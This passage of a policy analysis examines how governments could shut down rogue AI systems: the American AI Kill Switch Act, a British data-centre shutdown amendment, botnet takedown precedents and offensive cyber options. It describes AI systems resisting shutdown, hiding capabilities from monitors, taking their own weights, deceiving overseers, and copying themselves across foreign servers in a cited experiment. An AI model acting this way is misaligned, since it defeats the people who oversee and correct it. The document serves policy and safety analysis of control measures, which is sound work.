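The main American proposal focuses on developers. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

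Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. Any of these events would count, as long as it happened outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
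- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by loosening its safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without permission.

After determining that such an incident has occurred, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to take proportionate action. The secretary would act through the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill envisages graduated measures, such as slowing or suspending the system, disabling one capability, moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version, and shutting the system down completely. Officials would have to consider whether a measure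 might disrupt critical infrastructure.

The company would carry out the order itself. The department would get no direct access to developers' servers and no universal switch, according to the news agency Anadolu. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn affected users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check by audit or inspection. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

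A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's general requirements and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine far exceeds the daily revenue of a company that takes in $500 million a year, which is about $1.4 million, but is only about 15% of daily revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. The department could impose a fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so the fine would punish a refusal rather than stop a system. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene.

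The bill's coverage has gaps. Read literally, the revenue test excludes a newly released model because it earned nothing the year before, although the department could change the definitions by rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in that prompted the bill began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, and either fact may put it outside the bill. The department could reply that the test exemption no longer applies once the agents are loose on the internet, since the bill defines red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws) as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing", which it doesn't define.

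The bill leaves a larger gap in the case of the agent on leased hardware. The mid-sized firm probably earns too little to be covered. The developer may well be covered, but it has no control over the agent. An order would therefore go to the developer, which could not obey it, and not to the companies that could turn off the machines. This supports a general complaint by Colgan and colleagues that current proposals settle who should decide to stop a system but not how anyone would do it.

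At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress does not, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership in January. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will control the next Congress and may find some Republican support, but that President Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry.

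### The British shutdown amendment

British proposals put more of the duty on data centres. In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel sought to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which brings data centres under Britain's cyber regulations. His amendment would allow regulations to give a minister "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems they use or deploy, in an AI security or operational emergency.

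Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data centres would have to install the equipment needed to comply and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could resume only after taking mitigation measures and introducing incident monitoring. The government would have to give as much notice as possible, and operators could challenge the decision in the High Court. Eleven MPs and the campaign group ControlAI supported the plan, but the government did not.

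This kind of power would work much better than the American bill against the agent on leased hardware, because the order would go to someone with access to the machines. The exercises matter too, because a data centre that has never tried to isolate one customer's AI system will probably struggle to do so in an emergency.

A shutdown power could miss smaller data centres. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the main bill covers standalone data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing load, and those serving only their owner's needs with at least 10 megawatts. Two eight-chip servers can run a trillion-parameter model and together draw roughly 20 kilowatts, so about 50 such pairs would fit under the lower threshold. If a shutdown power had the same limits, an escaped system could run many copies in data centres the power didn't cover. An amendment proposed by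 Baroness Kidron, listed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would partly address this by extending the bill to a smaller data centre if the regulator thought an incident there could seriously affect the economy or daily life.

In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed his own version. He called it a "vital safety net" and stressed that it would be a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government resisted, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". That is true of AI in general but a weak answer to a proposal for turning off a particular system or building.

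The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as learning how AI security incidents occur and preventing repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical commentary, says the amendment would give ministers broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Companies that sell to British customers would have a reason to comply, but a criminal group would not. When the government tabled this amendment, it had not adopted the proposed shutdown power, and the bill was still before Parliament.

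### Whether a kill switch would work

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, says it is "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately to solve a cyber intrusion. The July incident supports his view, since OpenAI learned of its part a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. If a company then took the full 15 days to report, the department would hear about the attack roughly three weeks after it ended. The power would help more in a longer incident, or if a company knew about a problem and kept the system running for commercial reasons.

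Thierer also fears a false baseline of safety, in which companies meet the government's requirements and do no more. That is a fair criticism of many regulations, but a working off switch is a modest requirement, and a company with a better one could keep it. His worry that a government might use its power to silence an information service for political reasons is harder to dismiss. Similar fears helped defeat a proposal for an American "internet kill switch" in 2010.

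In MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, Lieu replies that the bill is targeted and would neither dictate how companies build models nor prevent their development. Its supporters add that the response can match the severity of the incident. These points answer the complaint about harm to innovation better than the one about abuse. The safeguards against abuse, a report to Congress and judicial review, both come after the order has taken effect.

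In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The American bill names an official and defines the systems, but it is much vaguer about when to act. It counts an unintended goal as an incident even if it harms nobody, and agents routinely pursue unintended goals in small ways. The bill's proportionality requirement helps, but the official who gives the order also judges whether it is proportionate. If a government can't say clearly when it would shut down a system at home, it will find it even harder to reassure other countries about a tool that could shut down theirs.

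Thierer also argues that regulation could put American companies at a disadvantage because American law does not govern Chinese systems. Someone requesting offensive tools could cite this limit on American law as the reason for needing them. Britain has a similar problem even with friendly countries. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the objection that British firms rely heavily on foreign technology, and a switch in a British data centre does not stop a model running in Virginia.

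### The remaining cases

In the remaining cases, no developer, host or court can stop the system in time, but a cyber operation could. Colgan and colleagues warn that failures of the separate steps for stopping a system are not independent. A capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, falsify the monitoring, or compromise the computers that would carry out the order. Multiplying the steps' failure rates could therefore underestimate the number of these cases. If each of the five steps before a power cut failed one time in five, independently of the others, all five would fail in only one incident in 3,125, but the actual rate could be higher.

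Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one incident in 20 involves a system that can make each step fail 70% of the time:

share of incidents in which all five steps fail = 0.95 × 0.2⁵ + 0.05 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.87%

That is about one incident in 115, 27 times as many as before, and more than 96% of them involve the capable kind of system. This strengthens the case for offensive tools because total failure is less of a fluke than it looks, but it also weakens the case because the systems that survive the ordinary steps will tend to be good at surviving a cyber operation.

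A hostile host can also make several steps fail together, and then the system itself may be quite ordinary. Hacking has more to offer there, because the obstacle is a person or a border. With that in mind, these cases are left:

1. A system runs on known machines abroad, the host refuses to switch them off, and the local government won't compel it. The host may be taking criminals' money, or may just not believe the warning.
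2. Criminals run open or stolen weights on their own hardware in a country that shelters them. The developer can do nothing and there is no separate host to ask.
3. Copies run on hijacked computers that investigators can locate but whose owners they can't persuade or reach in time. Some of these machines will be at home, where a court may be able to authorise changes to them. For most countries, the majority will probably be abroad.
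4. A foreign state has lost control of a system in its own facility and denies it. This is the most dangerous case to act on, since the target is a rival's national laboratory and the denial might be true.
5. A system runs at a known site at home, its operator won't or can't act, and a court would take too long.

The domestic site is the easiest case to remove from the list. Police can physically enter the building, so the government needs only a fast legal power, which something like the British amendment would supply. With such a law in place, the remaining cases would almost all be abroad, apart from the hijacked computers at home.

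An ally with its own shutdown power could stop a system on request, so some foreign cases would not require offensive cyber tools either. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence, which could in principle stop a system wherever it was. Axios notes that existing versions would need to be made more secure and that countries would have to agree to install them. The proposal would not affect chips that criminals already own.

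The list leaves out two kinds of system that ordinary steps can't stop, because hacking may not stop them either. Nobody can hack a system they haven't located, and a system with copies in thousands of places may survive any operation that reaches only some of them. Gruetzemacher distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is impossible from those in which it is extremely costly. For the impossible ones, he recommends investing in resilience to limit what the system can attack.

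No one seems to have published an estimate of how common the remaining cases would be. They do not include the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2025 and 2026, because each company could stop its own models. For now the remaining cases are plausible but hypothetical, and most would require a government to gain access to particular machines in another country without that country's consent, probably within hours.

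## Taking down criminally operated systems with court orders

Police have long removed harmful software from computers whose owners don't know it is there. Their usual target is a botnet, a network of hijacked computers run by one controller. Botnets resemble the remaining cases in that the controller often lives in a country that won't arrest him, the machines belong to bystanders, and no developer can switch the software off. American and European police have still broken up many botnets with court orders, mostly without the armed forces. If the same method works on AI systems, the case for military tools is weaker.

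### One warrant for thousands of computers

A US federal judge can normally issue a search warrant only for property in the judge's own district. There are 94 districts, and a large botnet may have victims in all of them. In 2013 the Justice Department complained that coordinating 94 simultaneous warrants was impossible in practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024). Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, an amendment that took effect in 2016, lets one magistrate judge authorise investigators to search computers remotely, and to seize or copy information stored on them, in any number of districts. The investigation must concern a violation of the part of US anti-hacking law that covers damage to computers, and the damaged computers must be in at least five districts.

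The rule mentions searching, seizing and copying, but a takedown usually requires deleting something. Prosecutors treat the malware as stored information that is both evidence of a crime and a tool for committing it, so they count removing it as seizing it. The preparation may also need a warrant. The Department of Justice pointed out, when it argued for changing the rule, that freeing a computer can require finding out which version of the malware it runs, and that this may count as a search.

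To get the warrant, investigators must show probable cause, which requires more than a reasonable suspicion but not better than even odds. They then normally have 14 days to carry out the warrant. They must make reasonable efforts to notify the computers' owners, for example through a public notice or the owners' internet providers. A judge can let them delay the notice, generally for up to 30 days after the operation, to avoid warning the botnet's controllers.

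The next steps depend on how the botnet is built. Cyclops Blink, which prosecutors attributed to Russian military intelligence, consisted of thousands of infected network devices and a smaller number of devices that passed orders to them. The FBI disabled the devices that passed on orders, and the botnet's operators lost control of the rest without the FBI entering them. In Kelihos, a criminal botnet, tens of thousands of computers passed orders to one another. The FBI fed them false routing information until they communicated only with an FBI server that passed on no orders.

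### What the takedowns changed and how long they lasted

Most of the big takedowns have used the botnet's own infrastructure to disable it. In January 2021 police took over the servers behind Emotet, a botnet that criminals rented out to deliver other malware, and replaced the malware stored there with a file of their own. Infected computers downloaded the file as a routine update. It cut them off from their controllers and, in April, uninstalled Emotet. Police outside the United States planted the file, so in effect they changed the software on American computers, with the FBI's cooperation.

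The FBI did something similar to Qakbot in August 2023. According to the Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the FBI routed the botnet's traffic through its own servers and used them to make infected computers "in the United States and elsewhere" download an uninstaller. The operation left other malware and the owners' files alone.

PlugX, malware that a hacking group developed with Chinese government money, came with a command to delete itself. In September 2023, the French security firm Sekoia found a server that controlled it, and Courthouse News reports that French police had taken over the infrastructure by July 2024. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* says the FBI tested the command before using it and confirmed that it didn't affect the computers' legitimate functions.

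The KV botnet consisted of old home and office routers, which Chinese state hackers used to hide where their attacks on infrastructure came from. The Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* describes how the FBI deleted the malware and blocked the routers' contact with the botnet. Restarting a router removed the block and left the device open to reinfection.

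Operation Endgame is a series of international police actions, begun in 2024, against the malware that criminals use to gain initial access to computers. *Operation Endgame continues* (2026), from Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, covers the June 2026 phase, and Cybernews' *Europol disrupts Gootloader, two other major malware operations* covers the November phase. Some of the clean-up reached ordinary websites. Security Point Break (2026) reports that 14,971 WordPress sites were cleaned in June.

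| Takedown | Legal authority and countries | What police seized | What they changed on victims' machines | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, 2021 | National court orders; eight countries | Control servers | An update disconnected the malware, then removed it; about 1.6 million machines had been infected | Returned in November 2021 |
| Qakbot, 2023 | US court orders; seven countries | Servers and $8.6 million in cryptocurrency | An uninstaller; the Department of Justice identified over 700,000 infected machines, more than 200,000 of them American | Police targeted it again in May 2025 |
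| KV botnet, announced in January 2024 | US court orders; US machines only | No seizures announced | The FBI deleted malware from hundreds of routers and blocked their connections | Researchers reported rebuilding in late 2024 |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | Nine US warrants, and national law elsewhere; ten countries | Control infrastructure | The self-delete command; the Department of Justice counted about 4,258 US computers and networks | Infected USB drives could still spread it |
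| Endgame, June 2026 | National authorities; eight countries | 326 servers and 142 domains, per Eurojust | Police removed hidden access from thousands of websites | One of the three targets, StealC, returned |
| Endgame, November 2026 | National authorities, including a US court; nine countries | 235 servers and 257 domains, per Cybernews | Police helped to clean 681 websites | Too early to tell |

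Police sometimes clean far fewer infected machines than they identify. On the day the FBI announced the Qakbot operation, Krebs on Security (2023) reported that the FBI had removed the malware from tens of thousands of computers. The total probably rose afterwards, but many of the 700,000 machines identified as infected may have been switched off, replaced or already clean.

Countries cooperated even less consistently in the PlugX case. Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts* reports infections in more than 170 countries. Sekoia worried about the legality of cleaning them all itself and left the decision to each state. heise's *Botnet Plug-X* says that 34 countries received data and options for cleaning up, but only ten acted. Ten countries could in principle cover a large share, since about 15 had over 80% of the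 infections. The results outside the United States look modest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports 59,475 disinfection commands aimed at 5,539 internet addresses, compared with about 2.5 million infections that researchers had seen.

Most of these networks came back in some form. Emotet returned after ten months. Securing Industry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware* says the May 2025 phase targeted new variants and successor groups that had emerged since the 2024 takedowns. StealC, which steals passwords, returned less than five months after police acted against it in June 2026. Security Affairs' *Europol Disrupts StealC and Amadey Malware Infrastructure in Operation Endgame* reports that Microsoft had linked StealC and a companion program to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first half of May, before police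 acted. That is about 10,000 a day, so such a network can regrow quickly if its operators stay free.

The operators usually stay free. Fortune (2024) reports four arrests in the first phase of Operation Endgame. In May 2025 authorities obtained 20 arrest warrants, according to Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025). But a warrant achieves little if the suspect stays in a country that won't extradite him. Network Security Magazine's *Operation Endgame Takes Down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC Servers* says police announced no arrests in November 2026.

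The Dutch police seem right to treat takedowns as ongoing work rather than a single decisive strike. Blik op Nieuws' *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* reports that they have watched continuously for new StealC servers since June. Police have taken down 102 of these so far, and the Dutch force was responsible for 80. This approach requires a legal process that police can repeat every week.

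### TrickBot

In one case, the armed forces and a private company attacked the same botnet within weeks of each other. TrickBot had infected more than a million computers, and in autumn 2020 American officials feared that criminals would use it to spread ransomware during the presidential election. On 22 September somebody sent the infected computers a false configuration file. The file listed each computer's own address as the control server's, so the computers stopped receiving orders. Press reports, citing unnamed officials, attributed this to US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force.

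On 12 October Microsoft announced its own operation against TrickBot, carried out under a court order. The Congressional Research Service says the company relied on anti-hacking law, intellectual property law and claims for civil wrongs. With the order, Microsoft could ask hosting companies to disable TrickBot's control servers, and it kept doing so as the criminals set up replacements. By 18 October it claimed to have disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had found.

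Neither operation permanently disabled TrickBot. Officials had not expected the military one to, and the botnet was recovering within days. Microsoft's campaign probably did more lasting damage because it could also target replacement servers. But in November 2021 TrickBot was still able to help revive Emotet by installing it on computers TrickBot already controlled. TrickBot's operators retired it in early 2022, yet Hackread's *Operation Endgame Disrupts SocGholish Malware Infrastructure* lists it among the networks that police hit in May 2024, and Riehle, in *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*, lists it again for May 2025.

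The two operations were so close together that nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Cyber Command acted first and didn't need permission from any host, which could matter a great deal in an emergency. There is no sign that its method had longer-lasting effects than the lawsuit.

### Private companies under government direction

The White House memorandum of 12 August 2026, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, adds a route that does not require the armed forces or, in most foreign cases, a judge. It creates a programme in which vetted companies can propose operations against foreign criminal groups. Two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, oversee the programme. They must review every proposal, coordinate with each other and give written approval and direction before the company acts. The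 law firm WilmerHale (2026) therefore reads the memorandum as giving companies no right to "hack back" on their own.

The directors can't approve operations likely to cause deaths or serious injuries or to amount to a use of force, and it is unclear from the public text whether a more senior official could. A company must stop and report if it finds it has unintentionally targeted an American or a computer in the United States. If an operation affects constitutional rights, any judicial authorisation it needs must come first. The departments may also require each company to put up at least $1 million, a small sum for a large technology company, and a company that broke its contract would lose the money.

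Companies may also sign commercial agreements to receive threat information from other businesses and turn it into proposals. This could bring the government useful leads, but it also gives companies a commercial reason to propose operations, so the directors would have to be willing to reject proposals. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* warns that the memorandum lacks details that will determine whether the effort succeeds. The memorandum left many of them to operating procedures due within 60 days, by 11 October, and to a classified annex.

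The memorandum differs from a warrant mainly in who must approve an operation. Under Rule 41, investigators must persuade a judge who has no part in the operation, while the memorandum leaves approval to the officials who run the programme. But it lets the government act against computers in countries that would never cooperate with an American court. Just Security points out that nothing in the memorandum rules out using AI agents for these operations, so one AI agent could be used against another.

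### An AI agent on hijacked or rented servers

Suppose a criminal group runs an open-weight model with a trillion parameters on two rented servers. The group also controls 20,000 hijacked routers and home computers, which its AI agent uses to scan for victims, send fraudulent emails and hide its location. (Criminals have already used AI in attacks, though on a smaller scale.) The structure is much like that of Cyclops Blink, with the rented servers sending commands to the hijacked devices.

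Investigators could trace traffic from some of the hijacked machines to the servers. They could compel the hosting company to hand over the customer's records, as prosecutors did with Qakbot's infrastructure. They could also seize the servers under an ordinary warrant. A Rule 41 warrant would let them remove the agent's tools from the hijacked machines in the United States before the group connected those machines to another model. The existing legal theory should cover the weights, since they are a stored file that somebody is using to commit a crime. If the servers were in Germany or the Netherlands, German or Dutch police could do the same.

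The rule on multiple districts fits the rented servers less naturally, because it applies to computers that somebody has damaged without authorisation, and a server that criminals have rented under a false name may not be damaged. This should rarely matter, since the host can unplug the server.

#### Large models need scarce hardware

Botnets thrive on cheap devices that nobody looks after. A large model can't easily live on them. A home computer with a good graphics card might have 16 gigabytes of memory for a model, so spreading a one-terabyte model across such machines would take:

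1,000 ÷ 16 = 62.5, or at least 63 computers per copy

To produce each token, data would have to pass through all 63 in turn. If each hop over the internet takes 50 milliseconds, the delay alone is:

63 × 0.05 = 3.15 seconds per token

A 1,000-token plan would take over 52 minutes, compared with ten seconds for a copy running at 100 tokens a second on proper servers. Clever engineering or using computers in the same city would reduce the delay, but one machine going offline could interrupt the whole chain. Criminals who want a fast, large model therefore need data-centre hardware, which investigators can look for in far fewer places than home routers. Its owners also watch it more closely. Someone who has paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for a server is likely to notice a stranger using it and will want to remove them.

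This advantage disappears for smaller models. One with 8 billion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 8 gigabytes and fits on a single gaming computer. The threat then depends on whether a model of that size can do serious harm. Small models have been improving, so a government should not count on the hardware barrier lasting.

#### The system can adapt

Emotet downloaded updates without checking who had written them, and PlugX deleted itself when it received its self-delete command. Police could rely on these behaviors because they were the same on every infected machine. An AI agent may have no self-delete command. Police might be able to send it false instructions through the channel it uses, but it could notice that the instructions made no sense, ask for confirmation or switch to another channel.

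Human operators already resist takedowns. In 2024 the FBI took control of the infrastructure behind a botnet of more than 200,000 devices, run by a Beijing company that worked with Chinese state hackers. The Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China* says that someone tried and failed to stop the operation by flooding the FBI's servers with traffic. An AI agent with access to the same botnet could try many other countermeasures within minutes.

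Testing would also become harder. The FBI extensively tested the commands it used against this botnet and the KV botnet before sending them to strangers' devices. It could do this because it knew what software it would find on those devices. If an agent rewrites its tools for each machine, a command that is safe on one computer might damage another, and a judge would have good reason to hesitate to authorize it.

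These operations are also slow. The FBI acted against the Beijing company's botnet more than a year after researchers identified it in July 2023, and the first American warrant for PlugX came about eleven months after Sekoia's discovery. Some of that delay is avoidable, and a court can approve a warrant in hours if the evidence is ready. But investigators still need to understand a system before they can safely alter it on thousands of machines, and that may take longer than the week the RAND players had.

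#### Weights can be copied

A botnet's value lies largely in the machines it has infected, so when police clean those machines, its controllers have to infect new ones. A criminal group that loses its AI servers loses rented hardware and perhaps some records, but it can restart from any copy of the weights it has kept or can download.

A takedown would still deprive the group of its hijacked machines, stolen credentials and accounts, which helps a lot if police keep doing it. The StealC operation suggests that the problem would shrink but still need constant attention.

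#### There may be no criminal

Botnet warrants require a suspected crime. For the relevant offences, someone must have knowingly sent harmful code or intentionally entered a computer without permission. If an AI system escaped by accident, its developer may have done neither, and nobody can charge the system itself because it is not a person. The memorandum has a similar gap. It permits operations against foreign "groups", and software running by itself is not obviously a group.

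Investigators often won't know at first whether a human is behind an attack, so they could seek a warrant in good faith on the suspicion that one is. That suspicion is harder to justify once a developer says the system is its own and has escaped. A short amendment to the rule could cover such cases, and it would be odd for a government to ask for military tools first.

### How many of the remaining cases this covers

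Strictly speaking, court-ordered takedowns also use offensive cyber tools, because the FBI affects a stranger's computer without the owner's consent when it sends an uninstaller there. But police usually get access by taking over the controller's servers, and the commands they send work only on machines that the malware has already infected. They don't need to enter foreign data centres years in advance in case an AI system someday runs there.

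Court orders work best against hijacked computers in the government's own country. A warrant can cover thousands of them, the owners are victims who will mostly welcome the help, and the action doesn't infringe another country's sovereignty. Court orders also work when a domestic operator won't act and investigators suspect a crime, since a judge can authorise them to seize the servers. Using them against an escaped AI system with no criminal behind it would require the legal change just described.

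Foreign governments can cooperate by cleaning hijacked computers in their own countries, but PlugX shows that many won't. Commands sent through a captured control server can still reach computers across borders, as they did with Qakbot. Other states seem to have tolerated this when the command only removed malware, but they might object to a command that shut down software running on expensive servers. Roberto Baldoni, the first head of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, makes a similar distinction in an article for CEPA, an American think tank. He would let companies take narrow, reversible measures on systems they control, under rules set in advance, but says that entering a third country's infrastructure requires government authorisation.

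A host that refuses to act is harder to deal with, but not always out of reach. Network Security Magazine reports that StealC's operators had moved some of their servers to a "bulletproof" host, meaning one that ignores complaints about its customers. That host went down in late October 2026. Taking down such a host depends on finding a government somewhere along the chain that will cooperate, so a court order is little use if the host and its government are both unwilling.

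Criminals who run a model on their own hardware in a country that shelters them are beyond the reach of an American warrant, but they could still be targeted under the memorandum. Such an operation would require offensive tools, though civilian departments would direct it. Neither route is suitable for a foreign state's own laboratory, because a judge has no authority there and the memorandum excludes institutional parts of foreign governments.

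Court orders and police cooperation therefore work fairly well for domestic cases and perhaps for a good share of the hijacked machines abroad, if there is time to prepare. They do little in countries that refuse to help. Anyone requesting military tools for those countries would need to explain what a military unit could do against a criminal group's servers that a civilian team under the memorandum could not. The most likely answer is that the unit would already have access when the crisis began.

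## Disabling a system that has spread across networks or borders

A rogue system beyond the reach of courts and police may run at one known foreign site, or it may have spread so widely that nobody knows where all its copies are. The two situations call for different tools, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

### One foreign host that refuses to help

Suppose a criminal group runs a trillion-parameter model on two rented servers. The data centre's owner ignores complaints, and the local courts don't answer foreign requests. Investigators know which building the servers are in and which customer account is renting them.

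A government that wants to disable this model by hacking must identify exactly which machines run it and gain access to them or to the system that manages them. An internet address may lead only to a relay or to equipment that many customers share. The government also has to know the site well enough to predict how its payload will affect other customers and to guess where the criminals keep their backups. Afterward, it needs a way to check the result, because a server that stops responding may have been erased, or someone may have unplugged it and moved its disks.

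The payload could have several effects, and the longer-lasting ones are generally harder to justify. Stopping the program that runs the model does little damage, but the criminals can restart it in minutes. Erasing the weights works until they get another copy, which they can simply download if the model is open-weight. Blocking the machine's network connection keeps the model running but cuts it off from its victims until someone at the site restores the connection. Damaging the hardware would probably keep the group offline longest, since the servers are expensive and hard to replace. It would also destroy the property of a host who may only be stubborn, and the host's government could more easily call it a use of force.

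The nearest precedent is Operation Glowing Symphony, a US Cyber Command attack on the Islamic State's online propaganda in November 2016, which did not involve AI. Cyber Command's operators had spent months getting into the group's accounts and servers, starting with a deceptive email, and had learned that most of the propaganda passed through about ten of those accounts and servers. They then deleted files and locked the administrators out. Some of the servers were in countries that were not at war with anyone involved, and American officials argued beforehand about whether to tell those governments.

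Participants said the group's media output was much weaker six months after the operation, while other officials told reporters that the group had soon restored material or moved it to new servers. Both accounts could be true, since the operators kept attacking what the group rebuilt. The operation shows that a state can disable services on foreign hosts without the hosts' help, but it took months to prepare even though the group had poor security.

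*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) reviews why publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, and identifies three characteristics that have confined most of them to tactical uses. Switching off two servers is a tactical use, so this record gives more reason to doubt that governments could defeat a worldwide system than to doubt that they could complete this narrower task.

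### Why access usually has to come first

A payload is useless until someone finds a weakness in the particular host's defences, and nobody can predict whether that will take a day or a year. The payload also needs testing on similar equipment, so the government must know what equipment the host has. If a government starts this work only when the crisis begins, the system continues to do harm in the meantime. A government that prepositions does the work early and avoids this delay.

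Nobody knows in advance which data centre a rogue system will run in. Suppose 400 data centres in uncooperative countries could run an advanced model, and an agency keeps hidden access to 20 of them. If the rogue system were equally likely to appear in any of the 400, the agency would be ready only 5% of the time. Good intelligence about which hosts shelter criminals would improve those odds considerably.

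Access also decays as hosts update software, replace machines and change passwords. If an agency loses 5% of its hidden access points each month:

share left after a year = 0.95¹² ≈ 54%

The agency would have to keep breaking into foreign networks to stay ready for an emergency that might never come. It could instead look for a flaw in management software that many data centres use. That would largely remove the need to guess which data centre to target, but the flaw would also let it into data centres that have nothing to do with criminals.

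AI may be making early access less necessary. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline* describes serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by just under 70% of the websites whose server language is known. Researchers found the flaws in mid-August with the help of AI. When details leaked shortly before the fixes were due, governments across Europe took websites offline. Security experts told CNBC that attackers now need only hours to exploit flaws that once took weeks or months to find and use.

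That claim is plausible, but this case only partly supports it. The researchers had known about the flaws for some time, and on the afternoon the fixes came out, the director of the PHP Foundation said there was no evidence yet of a working exploit. A flaw in a website's software also doesn't necessarily give an attacker access to the servers running a model. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence, because OpenAI's agents gained control of several clusters in under 13 hours.

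If AI lets governments break into networks quickly and reliably, they could wait until they had a target, and the case for hidden access in peacetime would be much weaker. They would still need tools and trained people, but not an existing presence in other countries' networks. Hosts can also use AI to find and fix their own flaws, so it is unclear whether emergency access will get easier overall. Anyone requesting advance access should have to show, using current tests rather than experience from 2016, that breaking in after a rogue system is detected would take too long.

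### Copies elsewhere

A successful operation against one host may not stop the system. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", the short period in which a capable system has escaped but has no backup machines and still depends on computers that investigators can identify. An operation against a single host would be most valuable during this window.

One experiment suggests how little time a government might have before a rogue system spreads across borders. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) started an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters on a server in Canada and gave it one prompt. The model broke into a server in the United States, installed a working copy of itself and passed on the prompt. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy to one in India. The whole chain took 2 hours and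 41 minutes, and no human intervened.

The researchers had made the targets easy. Each had one simple flaw, no intrusion detection, and login details that an intruder could find. The agents also knew where to look for the next server. Outside a laboratory, a model would have to find vulnerable machines with enough graphics memory to run it, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle. In separate tests against one of these targets, the same model succeeded in 33% of the runs it didn't refuse.

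Those figures allow a rough estimate of how fast defenders would have to work. Suppose every copy tries to copy itself once an hour and succeeds with probability *p*. The number of copies then grows by a factor of 1 + *p* each hour. To make it shrink, defenders must remove more than this share of the copies every hour:

*p* / (1 + *p*)

With a success rate of 33%, defenders would have to remove about 25% of all copies every hour to stop the number from growing. With 6%, the rate a larger model achieved at the third link of a test chain, they would have to remove about 6%. At the 33% rate, one copy would become about 940 in a day if it never ran out of suitable servers, though it would run out. Against well-defended servers the success rate may be close to zero, and a single takedown might then be enough. But if copying works even occasionally, a government that needs weeks to get into each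 server will fall behind. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for an organisation just to detect an intruder.

Larger models also take longer to copy. The larger model in these experiments had about 119 gigabytes of weights, which take around 16 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A government would have somewhat longer to act against a model with a terabyte of weights. In some runs the agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. Erasing the weights on every infected server would not prevent such downloads.

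Some copies might not be running. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that hides pieces of its weights on many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds signs that the authorities have relaxed, it reassembles the system. He therefore distinguishes containment, which stops a system from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat before the authorities lift their restrictions. This example is speculative, and a large model scattered across home computers would run very slowly. A much more ordinary case of the same problem is a criminal who keeps the weights on an unplugged hard drive.

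Even a short interruption may be worthwhile when lives are at risk. But anyone requesting offensive tools should state how much time they expect the operation to gain and how the government would use that time.

### Hundreds or thousands of machines

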